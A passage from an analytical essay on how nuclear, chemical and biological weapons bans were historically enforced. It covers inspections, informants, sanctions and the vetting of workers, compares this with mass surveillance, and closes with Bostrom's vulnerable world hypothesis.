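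| Iraq: germ weapons hidden after the ceasefire | 1991 | 1995 | 4 | Accounting mismatch |
| San Francisco: uncertified plasmid | 1977 | 1977 | Under 1 | Journalist |
| Los Angeles: Cline's gene therapy | 1980 | 1980 | Under 1 | Journalist |
| China: gene-edited babies | 2018 | 2018 | Under 1 | Journalist, then He's own publicity |

Inspectors exposed five of the 14 violations by visiting sites or noticing inconsistent figures. The Security Council had given them unusual powers in three of these cases, the two in Iraq and the one in Syria. Informants, defectors and exiles exposed three violations, journalists three and intelligence agencies two. As far as anyone has disclosed, none was discovered through routine monitoring of a whole population, though intelligence agencies rarely explain their methods.

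Outsiders took an average of seven years to discover the ten state violations with known dates. They found the seven nuclear violations soon enough, since none of the states involved is known to have had a bomb by then. They were too late to stop the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria from acquiring germ or chemical weapons.

These figures probably understate the average time it takes to discover a violation, because the table includes only violations that have been exposed. For example, a programme that began in 2010 and stays hidden until 2040 will have a delay of 30 years, but it is missing from the table today. Nobody knows what share of violators the table includes.

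### Taiwan

Taiwan's government started its nuclear weapons project in 1966, two years after China's first nuclear test, according to Cheung, in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. The earliest declassified sign that American officials suspected the project dates from June of that year, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. Taiwan's leaders wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, rather than keep a stockpile. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, thinks this was meant to be too fast for Washington or Beijing to stop. Most of the work would be done under peaceful cover, so that the unmistakable final stage would take less time than other governments needed to respond.

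Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. American analysts estimated in 1972 that it could produce enough plutonium for two bombs a year, according to the declassified records in Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007). Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium from spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. In 1976 the IAEA's head of safeguards made worrying discoveries at a Taiwanese research institute, and the State Department had what it called "conclusive evidence" that the institute was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology.

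Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop. The next year, IAEA inspectors detected attempts to use spent fuel outside the reactor site, in violation of safeguards, according to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein In Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016). In 1978, a visiting American team saw signs of secret enrichment. Chiang made new promises and complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

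The evidence that ended the programme came from Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel who became deputy director of the institute. He had worked on computer simulations of nuclear explosions and became a CIA informant in 1984. Cheung reports that Chang met an American officer every few months at safe houses in Taipei and photographed sensitive documents. The CIA took him and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988. President Chiang died that month. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, the Reagan administration had feared that a general might take power after his death and order the development of a bomb.

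American officials then confronted the new president, Lee Teng-hui, with evidence he could not deny. Taiwan shut down the reactor, and American specialists dismantled the plutonium plant before it had separated any plutonium and oversaw the removal of heavy water and spent fuel. Some Taiwanese still call Chang a traitor. Inspectors had found enough in the 1970s to win promises from Taiwan, but only an informant showed that the government was breaking them.

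### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until April 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a significant quantity, and said it had separated all the plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium to estimate when it had been separated. One variety, plutonium-241, turns into the element americium at a rate of about 5 per cent a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Plutonium separated three years before the sampling would have contained almost three times as much americium as plutonium separated one year before. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that was supposed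 to have come from the same operations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

American satellite photographs showed two places where the missing waste might be. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

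In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon, but feared a war that could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea. Instead it negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It has tested five more since.

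Nuclear safeguards worked as intended in North Korea in 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency caught a false declaration within months, in one of the most closed countries in the world, and other governments had 14 years to act before the first nuclear test. But those governments had no punishment that North Korea feared more than giving up the bomb, and the one most likely to work quickly could have started a war.

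### Iran

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Many specialists suspect that an intelligence agency supplied the information. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. American intelligence later concluded that Iran had halted an organised weapons project in autumn 2003.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. In a 2015 deal with six other governments, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. These limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Inspectors also gained access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The deal therefore lengthened *A*, the time a cheat would need, and shortened *D*, the time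 to detection.

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation in July.

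When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. In significant quantities, which count only the uranium-235, this comes to

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6.

IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has likewise said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). He added that this does not mean Iran has a weapon.

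The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) describes a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June, under which Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site with IAEA supervision. Fighting resumed within two weeks. In September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. Trump said in November that he did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

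Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that includes the 440 kg of HEU, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that by November 2026 nobody had checked the HEU for 17 months, far beyond the IAEA's one-month detection goal, and that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored much of the uranium.

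On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the move and either can veto new penalties. Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The four Western governments replied that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

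### Sanctions, allies and force

Governments found it fairly easy to punish individuals. Cline lost grants and He Jiankui went to prison. No government has that kind of authority over a state, so other countries have to threaten something the state values.

Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of economic sanctions works mainly on states that never start a weapons program. In his view, this makes sanctions look weaker than they are, because the visible cases are states like North Korea, which built its bomb in spite of them, and Iran, which kept enriching uranium. As an invented example, suppose 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If the threat of sanctions deters those 15, only the five with little to lose go ahead, and sanctions then fail to stop them. Because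 of this selection effect, an observer who counts only the sanctions imposed sees five failures and no successes.

Miller's evidence is a statistical analysis of nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions over proliferation, and case studies of Taiwan and South Korea. Congress made the threat of sanctions more credible in the late 1970s by passing laws that, under certain conditions, cut off aid to countries acquiring enrichment or reprocessing technology. Miller finds that states dependent on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes after that, but that sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way.

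The finding is plausible, but it rests on few cases, because few states have ever started such a programme. Other things also changed in the 1970s, when many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suppliers tightened their export rules. States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, which gives them less reason to want a bomb.

Gene Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, doubts that protection alone is enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons, because the ally may worry that its protector will not fight. He argues that the protector also has to threaten to leave if the ally seeks them, and promise to stay if it does not. His main evidence comes from archives on West Germany, which relied on American troops and was interested in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. He concludes that American threats to leave helped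 push West Germany to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A single case cannot show how often this method works. West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and his party was already more willing to sign than its conservative rivals. In *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka (2018) compares West Germany with Japan, South Korea and several smaller cases, and thinks American coercion mattered less than many analysts assume. He finds that keeping an ally from starting a programme is easier than stopping one, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence gives Washington its best leverage. Taiwan fits all three accounts, since it depended on the United States for its defence and its nuclear fuel.

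This kind of pressure lowers *f*, the fraction of actors who break the ban, without watching anyone more closely. It works only if the violator has something to lose and its protector is willing to take it away. China could have put much more pressure on North Korea, but it feared the country's collapse more than its nuclear weapons.

Military force has had mixed results. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, better hidden programme. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants, which probably lengthened *A*. They also led to the loss of inspections, so *D* is now much harder to estimate. If the uranium survived and Iran has a small hidden plant, other governments may have less warning than before the bombing.

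### Whether nuclear weapons spread

Max More argued in 2000 that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Eight states had nuclear weapons when he wrote: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India and Pakistan. North Korea has since become the ninth.

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. At the end of 1975 there were six, plus India, which had tested a device but not yet built an arsenal. Kennedy's forecast is an easy standard to beat, because he was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen "unless we are successful".

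Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons. Of these, 17 launched a weapons programme and ten acquired a bomb. One of the ten, South Africa, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, so eight of the 17 have no nuclear weapons today. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

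More was right that the ban did not stop every state from building nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their bombs show its limited reach more than cheating by its members. About 185 states have promised under the treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and North Korea is the only one known to have built them after joining. That is a success rate of about 99.5 per cent, well short of the 99.99 per cent that Merkle considered inadequate. The failure is serious, but it produced one more nuclear power rather than the general spread that Kennedy feared. Enforcement explains only part of this record, since most of these states never tried to build a bomb.

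The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. Their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Drafters had already dropped a paragraph about North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament.

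The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the treaty's legal obligations remain in force, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty survived earlier conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005 that also failed to agree on a final document. Inspections do not depend on these meetings, because each state has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But punishing violations requires governments to act together, and in 2026 they could not agree on a sentence about Iran or keep a paragraph about North Korea.

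## The surveillance these regimes did use

Mass surveillance is not known to have exposed any of these violations, but governments still did a lot of monitoring. They vetted nuclear workers and microbiologists, kept files on physicists, censored a magazine and spied on other states. Some of this enforced the bans, but much of the rest protected the nuclear powers' own arsenals and would have gone on without any treaty.

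### Vetting nuclear workers

During the Second World War, the FBI and military intelligence checked the backgrounds of researchers on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the checks permanent and required the FBI to report on each employee's "character, associations, and loyalty".

The US Department of Energy now runs the weapons laboratories and factories. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the department had over 13,000 federal employees in 2022, and its contractors employed over 120,000 people. Anyone who needs access to sensitive nuclear information or material must hold a special clearance. Officials told the auditors that "a significant percentage" of the workforce held one, but the report gives no exact number.

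A clearance lets the government examine parts of a person's life that most employers never see. Investigators study the applicant's past, and clearance holders must report certain later events by set deadlines, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Security*. They also face random drug tests, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. People who work with nuclear explosives and certain materials are in a further programme that continuously evaluates them for mental illness, alcohol and drug use, and anything else that might make them unreliable. Authorised staff around the most sensitive items must stay where they can see one another or the item.

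The vetting is fairly cheap but hard to keep up with. One Department of Energy office spent about $21 million in fiscal year 2007 to process roughly 52,000 clearances, or about $400 each, according to the department's *Inspection Report* on clearances. The department had a backlog of about 135,000 cases in 1988, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (1993), and took five years to clear nearly all of it. In 2014 it set up a programme to bring together warning signs about insiders, but more than eight years later it had not put seven required measures in place. A government that struggles to monitor its own nuclear weapons workers as closely as it has ordered would struggle much more to monitor everyone.

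### Files on the atomic scientists

The worst abuses concerned political opinions. After the war, the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied for civilian control of nuclear energy. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then pursued the group and smeared several members with selective leaks and allegations of communist sympathies. Officials often withheld relevant information from the scientists' lawyers on the pretext of national security. The FBI's file on Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, ran to more than 1,400 pages.

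Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, lost his clearance in 1954 after a hearing about his left-wing friends and his doubts about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI had tapped his telephone and passed on what he told his lawyers. In 2022 the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

The wartime checks missed real spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb. Fuchs had come with a British team, and the Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

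This episode is the best evidence for the critics' fear that a government will misuse the powers it takes to control a technology. The FBI and the committee mistreated people who had broken no rule about nuclear weapons, partly because those people disagreed with official policy. But Americans at the time also suspected communists in schools, unions and film studios, so the control of nuclear weapons was only one cause of the abuse.

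### Permission to handle dangerous germs

American microbiologists faced little vetting until after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 forbids laboratories from giving anyone access to listed germs and toxins without government approval, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The FBI searches electronic records for reasons to bar the applicant, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country.

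The Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, reported that 8,902 people at 230 registered institutions had approval at the end of 2024. That year it granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of whom were in the country unlawfully. The program also carried out 196 inspections and referred 14 matters to the FBI, but did not suspend any institution's registration.

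A records check finds only what someone has recorded, and Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, already had permission to work with anthrax. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have therefore also had to assess whether staff are suitable, and to keep reassessing them. At meetings in 2013, scientists and university administrators discussed the difficulties of applying the revised rules, according to a joint report on security in pathogen research (AAAS, APLU, AAU and FBI, 2013).

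Vetting works better on a small group than on a large one, even if the test is equally accurate. Suppose ten of the 8,902 approved people are dangerous, and a check catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would flag nine dangerous people and about 89 harmless ones, so roughly one flagged person in 11 would be dangerous, and investigators could interview all 98 properly. If the government ran the same check on 340 million people, of whom 1,000 were dangerous, it would flag 900 dangerous people and about 3.4 million harmless ones. Only about one flagged person in 3,800 would be dangerous, and there would be too many to interview properly.

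### The prosecution of Thomas Butler

Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University in Lubbock, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. About 60 FBI agents went there. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said investigators had pressed him to sign. Prosecutors eventually charged him with 69 offences, including lying to the FBI, smuggling plague samples into the country and defrauding his university.

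The government had a serious case. Fifteen months after the anthrax letters, agents had to treat missing plague as a possible theft, and Butler's changing account made their work harder. He had also sent plague samples to Tanzania without the required export licence, in a package with a misleading label. Prosecutors said he had kept drug-company money that belonged to the university.

In December 2003 the jury acquitted Butler of lying about the vials and of most of the other charges concerning plague. It convicted him on 47 counts, three about the Tanzanian package and 44 about money. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005. Nobody has established what happened to the vials.

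Many scientists thought the prosecution excessive. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine wrote to the attorney general, worried that it would discourage researchers from working on dangerous diseases. Butler's supporters thought that prosecutors had added the financial charges, which came from an unrelated dispute with his employer, because the plague case was weak. The verdict partly supports them, since the jury rejected the most alarming accusations, but the jury also found that Butler had broken the law. The case gave other scientists a reason not to report a missing vial, and the system depends on such reports.

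### Information that is secret from birth

Physicists tried secrecy before governments did. In spring 1939 Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing discoveries about nuclear fission, and some journals later agreed to hold papers back. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the leading American journal, concluded that a bomb must be possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

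The 1946 act went much further by making entire categories of nuclear information "born secret", or classified from the moment someone thinks of them until the government decides to release them. A private citizen who works out from library books how a nuclear weapon functions may therefore hold a state secret, even with no access to classified material.

The government used this rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had used published material, interviews and official factory tours to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of debates about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department obtained a draft of his article, and the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from printing it.

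Government lawyers argued that the article could save another country years of work, even if each fact in it was already public. In March, Judge Robert Warren agreed to block publication. He reasoned that silencing the magazine by mistake would do less harm than letting it publish an article that helped cause a nuclear war. The magazine's lawyers needed security clearances to read some of the papers in their own case.

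The government's position soon weakened when a researcher found a more revealing official report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had sat since someone declassified it by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in the November issue. Because the case ended early, no appeals court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

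In principle, the rule binds everyone in the United States, so it covers more people than any security clearance. But no official reads private manuscripts to enforce it, and the government learned about Morland's article because people showed the draft around. The rule restricts speech more than privacy, and it delayed publication in *The Progressive* by about six months.

Secrecy also did little to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, since it had spies at Los Alamos. Secrecy may have worked better against countries without such spies, though the physical difficulty of making plutonium and highly enriched uranium was probably a bigger obstacle.

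### Spies among the inspectors

Inspectors need to know where to look, and governments with large intelligence services can sometimes tell them. American satellite photographs showed the IAEA two suspicious sites in North Korea. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors in Iraq in 2002 and 2003, told the Security Council that in such a closed society defectors and intelligence agencies were "required to aid the inspection process", according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war. He added that inspectors had to assess information from these sources critically. American and British intelligence had reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the armies that invaded in March 2003 found no stockpiles.

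Information can also flow from inspectors to spies. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991, installed cameras at Iraqi sites. In 1996 American technicians set up equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. They also hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation. The investigation (Gellman, 1999) reported that the spying lasted three years and that UNSCOM neither knew about it nor benefited from it.

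The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraqi security services. Officials called the resulting intelligence a by-product of the search for weapons and denied any joint plan with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). When the hidden antennas became public, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover concealed weapons (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

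That defence has some merit, because the security services Washington was listening to were also hiding weapons and documents. But newspapers reported that the intelligence had helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. If so, inspections exposed Iraq to attack, the danger that Coe and Vaynman think makes arms control agreements so rare. Arms Control Today said the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors resume this work for almost four years. The scandal was not the only cause, since Iraq had stopped cooperating months before the reports appeared, but it gave Saddam a good excuse to keep inspectors out.

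The Institute for Science and International Security proposed using purpose to distinguish legitimate help from spying. Inspectors who find a suspicious machine may ask the supplier's government about it, even though this reveals something about Iraq. But a government should not use an inspection team to collect intelligence outside the team's mandate. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the UN agency did not know what was inside its own equipment.

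UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, also warned in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the right to go anywhere at any time and inspect anything relevant was unlikely to be a model for other inspections.

### Warrants for chemical inspectors

Chemical inspectors in the United States have much narrower powers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the government must ask a plant's owner for consent before an inspection, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one, even without evidence of wrongdoing, if the government shows, among other things, that the plant has to report its chemicals and that the inspectors chose it by the proper procedure.

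A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant if the owner refuses. The government must then show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, which may mean revealing the accuser's sources.

The U.S. Code also limits what inspectors learn. They normally may not examine financial, personnel, research or patent data, and samples may not go to a laboratory abroad. An FBI agent accompanies each team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Staff from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies need not fear penalties under other laws.

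These rules protect companies well, but the law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, even a challenge inspection, which the convention does not allow a state to refuse. Other governments, including any that are hiding weapons, could cite the American exception to keep inspectors out.

### A weapons law and a burned thumb

Although treaties bind states, the laws that implement them can apply to anyone. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer, bought another online, and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes usually noticed the chemicals, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Local police took no action, but postal inspectors put cameras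 around Haynes's home and caught Bond.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon. The second charge was possible because Congress had copied the convention's general purpose criterion into American law, which was therefore not limited to listed poisons. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* summarises the government's argument that Bond's conduct fitted the law's literal words, and that Congress could pass such a law to carry out a treaty.

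All nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond in 2014, though for different reasons. In *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress had not clearly meant the chemical weapons law to cover local crimes, which states could punish on their own. Preventing chemical warfare, he wrote, did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". He argued that under the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning a goldfish with vinegar could be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

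Justice Antonin Scalia thought the law plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional for that reason. He complained that the ruling left people unable to tell which uses of a toxic chemical were federal crimes. This is a fair criticism, but prosecutors had rarely used the law in borderline cases. The government could identify only a handful of cases under it, and most involved terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances.

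A ban defined by purpose gives prosecutors a great deal of discretion, and in Bond's case the courts took years to correct them.

### How many people the regimes watched

The number of people the American government vets for nuclear and pathogen work roughly measures how far these regimes reach into a population. The table compares it with figures for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Those figures come from BStU, the archive that keeps the Stasi's files, and East Germany's population of 16 million comes from DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). The American shares assume a population of 340 million.

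| Group | Role | Number | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department staff and contractors, 2022 | Watched, if they hold clearances | About 133,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| People approved for listed germs and toxins in the US, 2024 | Watched | 8,902 | 1 in 38,000 |
| Stasi full-time staff, 1988 | Watching | 91,015 | 1 in 176 |
| Stasi informers, 1988 | Watching | 189,000 | 1 in 85 |

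The two American groups together come to about 142,000 people, or one in 2,400 Americans. This overstates the number of cleared people at the Energy Department, since not every employee has a clearance. NNSA's *Personnel Security Program* says that the weapons agency held about half of the department's clearances. If the 52,000 that its service centre processed in 2007 were close to all it held, the department had roughly 100,000. But the estimate also leaves out soldiers who handle nuclear weapons, workers at nuclear power stations and cleared staff at other agencies. Even if the real total were ten times as high, it would include only one in 240 Americans.

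The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, opened mail, listened to conversations, secretly broke into homes and intimidated dissidents. Anyone in the country might attract its attention. To match its full-time staff in proportion to population, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police officers.

Most of the American vetting also exists because the United States has nuclear weapons to protect. A state that has given them up needs far fewer people with access to bomb designs, so the 133,000 figure is a poor measure of how much vetting a ban requires of its members. The Soviet Union placed a heavy burden on its nuclear weapons workers by housing them in closed cities that it left off public maps, but it did this to build weapons rather than to enforce a ban.

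### The intelligence services behind the bans

On these figures, the burden of enforcement fell on small groups of people, most of whom had chosen the work, and courts limited what officials could do to them. The McCarthy-era abuses are the main exception. This reasonably describes how the bans affected ordinary Americans, but it covers only the people the rules name and leaves out the foreign intelligence services that helped make the bans work.

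Those services contributed to at least five of the 14 exposures in the earlier table. They helped uncover both of Taiwan's plutonium projects, Libya's centrifuges and Syria's reactor, and they received the defector who described the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 2023 the United States appropriated about $100 billion for intelligence, roughly 600 times the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. Nobody outside the government knows how much of this went to tracking weapons proliferation, but even 1 per cent would be about six times the IAEA's safeguards budget.

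Some of that work involves collecting communications on a large scale. Under Section 702, enacted in 2008, American agencies have collected the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a separate warrant for each target. Officials have said that one of its purposes is to gather intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had more than 250,000 targets in 2023, and also picked up messages from Americans in contact with those targets. The collection is targeted, since analysts choose each person or organisation, but it is far broader than inspecting a factory.

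The United States and its rivals built their intelligence services for war and diplomacy, so using them to enforce a ban adds little cost. The same is true of the security cameras in Salisbury, which Britain had installed mainly to deal with ordinary crime. But the added cost is small only because the services and cameras had already been paid for. Without large intelligence services, these bans would have been much harder to enforce, and governments might have learned about Libya's centrifuges or Syria's reactor too late.

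Most of the publicly known intelligence came from informants, defectors, satellites and agents inside smuggling networks. None of these requires a government to monitor its own citizens, and the five exposures all concerned states or their suppliers. Bulk interception may have helped in ways that remain secret, so the premise that enforcement requires mass surveillance could be truer than it appears from the public record, but there is currently little evidence for it.

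Most countries have no intelligence service on the American scale and depend on what a few powers decide to tell them. In 2003 those powers were wrong about Iraq, and a small country on the Security Council had few ways to check their claims except through the UN inspectors.

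## Technologies with no scarce material to control

The five bans needed little or no mass surveillance, but a defender of the totalitarianism objection can reply that they were easy to enforce. Few states can make plutonium, few people want a cloned child, and an uncertified plasmid harmed nobody. A technology that anyone could use, that many people wanted and that could kill millions if misused once would have none of these advantages.

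Joy expected this century's technologies to need no scarce materials. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials, but he wrote of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

This contrast has so far been overstated for genetics, since people still need physical DNA and practised laboratory skill. But both may become easier to get, so Joy may have been early.

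### If atomic bombs were easy to make

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if Joy's description had been true of the atomic bomb. He imagines that Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. The government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

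Confiscating the materials would have been no easier, since glass is everywhere and people could hide batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live with paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

How much harm a weapon can do matters as well as how easy it is to make. Bostrom also imagines a weapon that takes five semi-skilled people a year to make. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

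He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon even if certain to be caught. In the formula *N* × *f* × *s*, setting *N* at eight billion and *f* at one in a million gives 8,000 attackers. To keep the expected number of successes down to one, the police would have to stop

1 − 1/8,000 ≈ 99.99%

of them. Merkle's demand for near-perfection, which was misplaced for most of the five bans, would be reasonable here. If only 9,000 licensed people had access to the weapon, the same share of attackers would give an expected 0.009 attempts, even with no policing at all. Restricting access is therefore extremely valuable, but in this example nobody can do it.

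Bostrom's remedy is "preventive policing", watching people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing such an attack. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software reviews the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He adds that a government would have to build the system before the dangerous discovery, because afterwards it might have only days or hours to act.

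Bostrom leaves open whether any such technology exists, and says his paper does not weigh the dangers of surveillance against its benefits. He accepts that surveillance could entrench a despotic government, and that it would do little about weapons that states want to use. For biology, he also suggests narrower protections, such as checking laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA.

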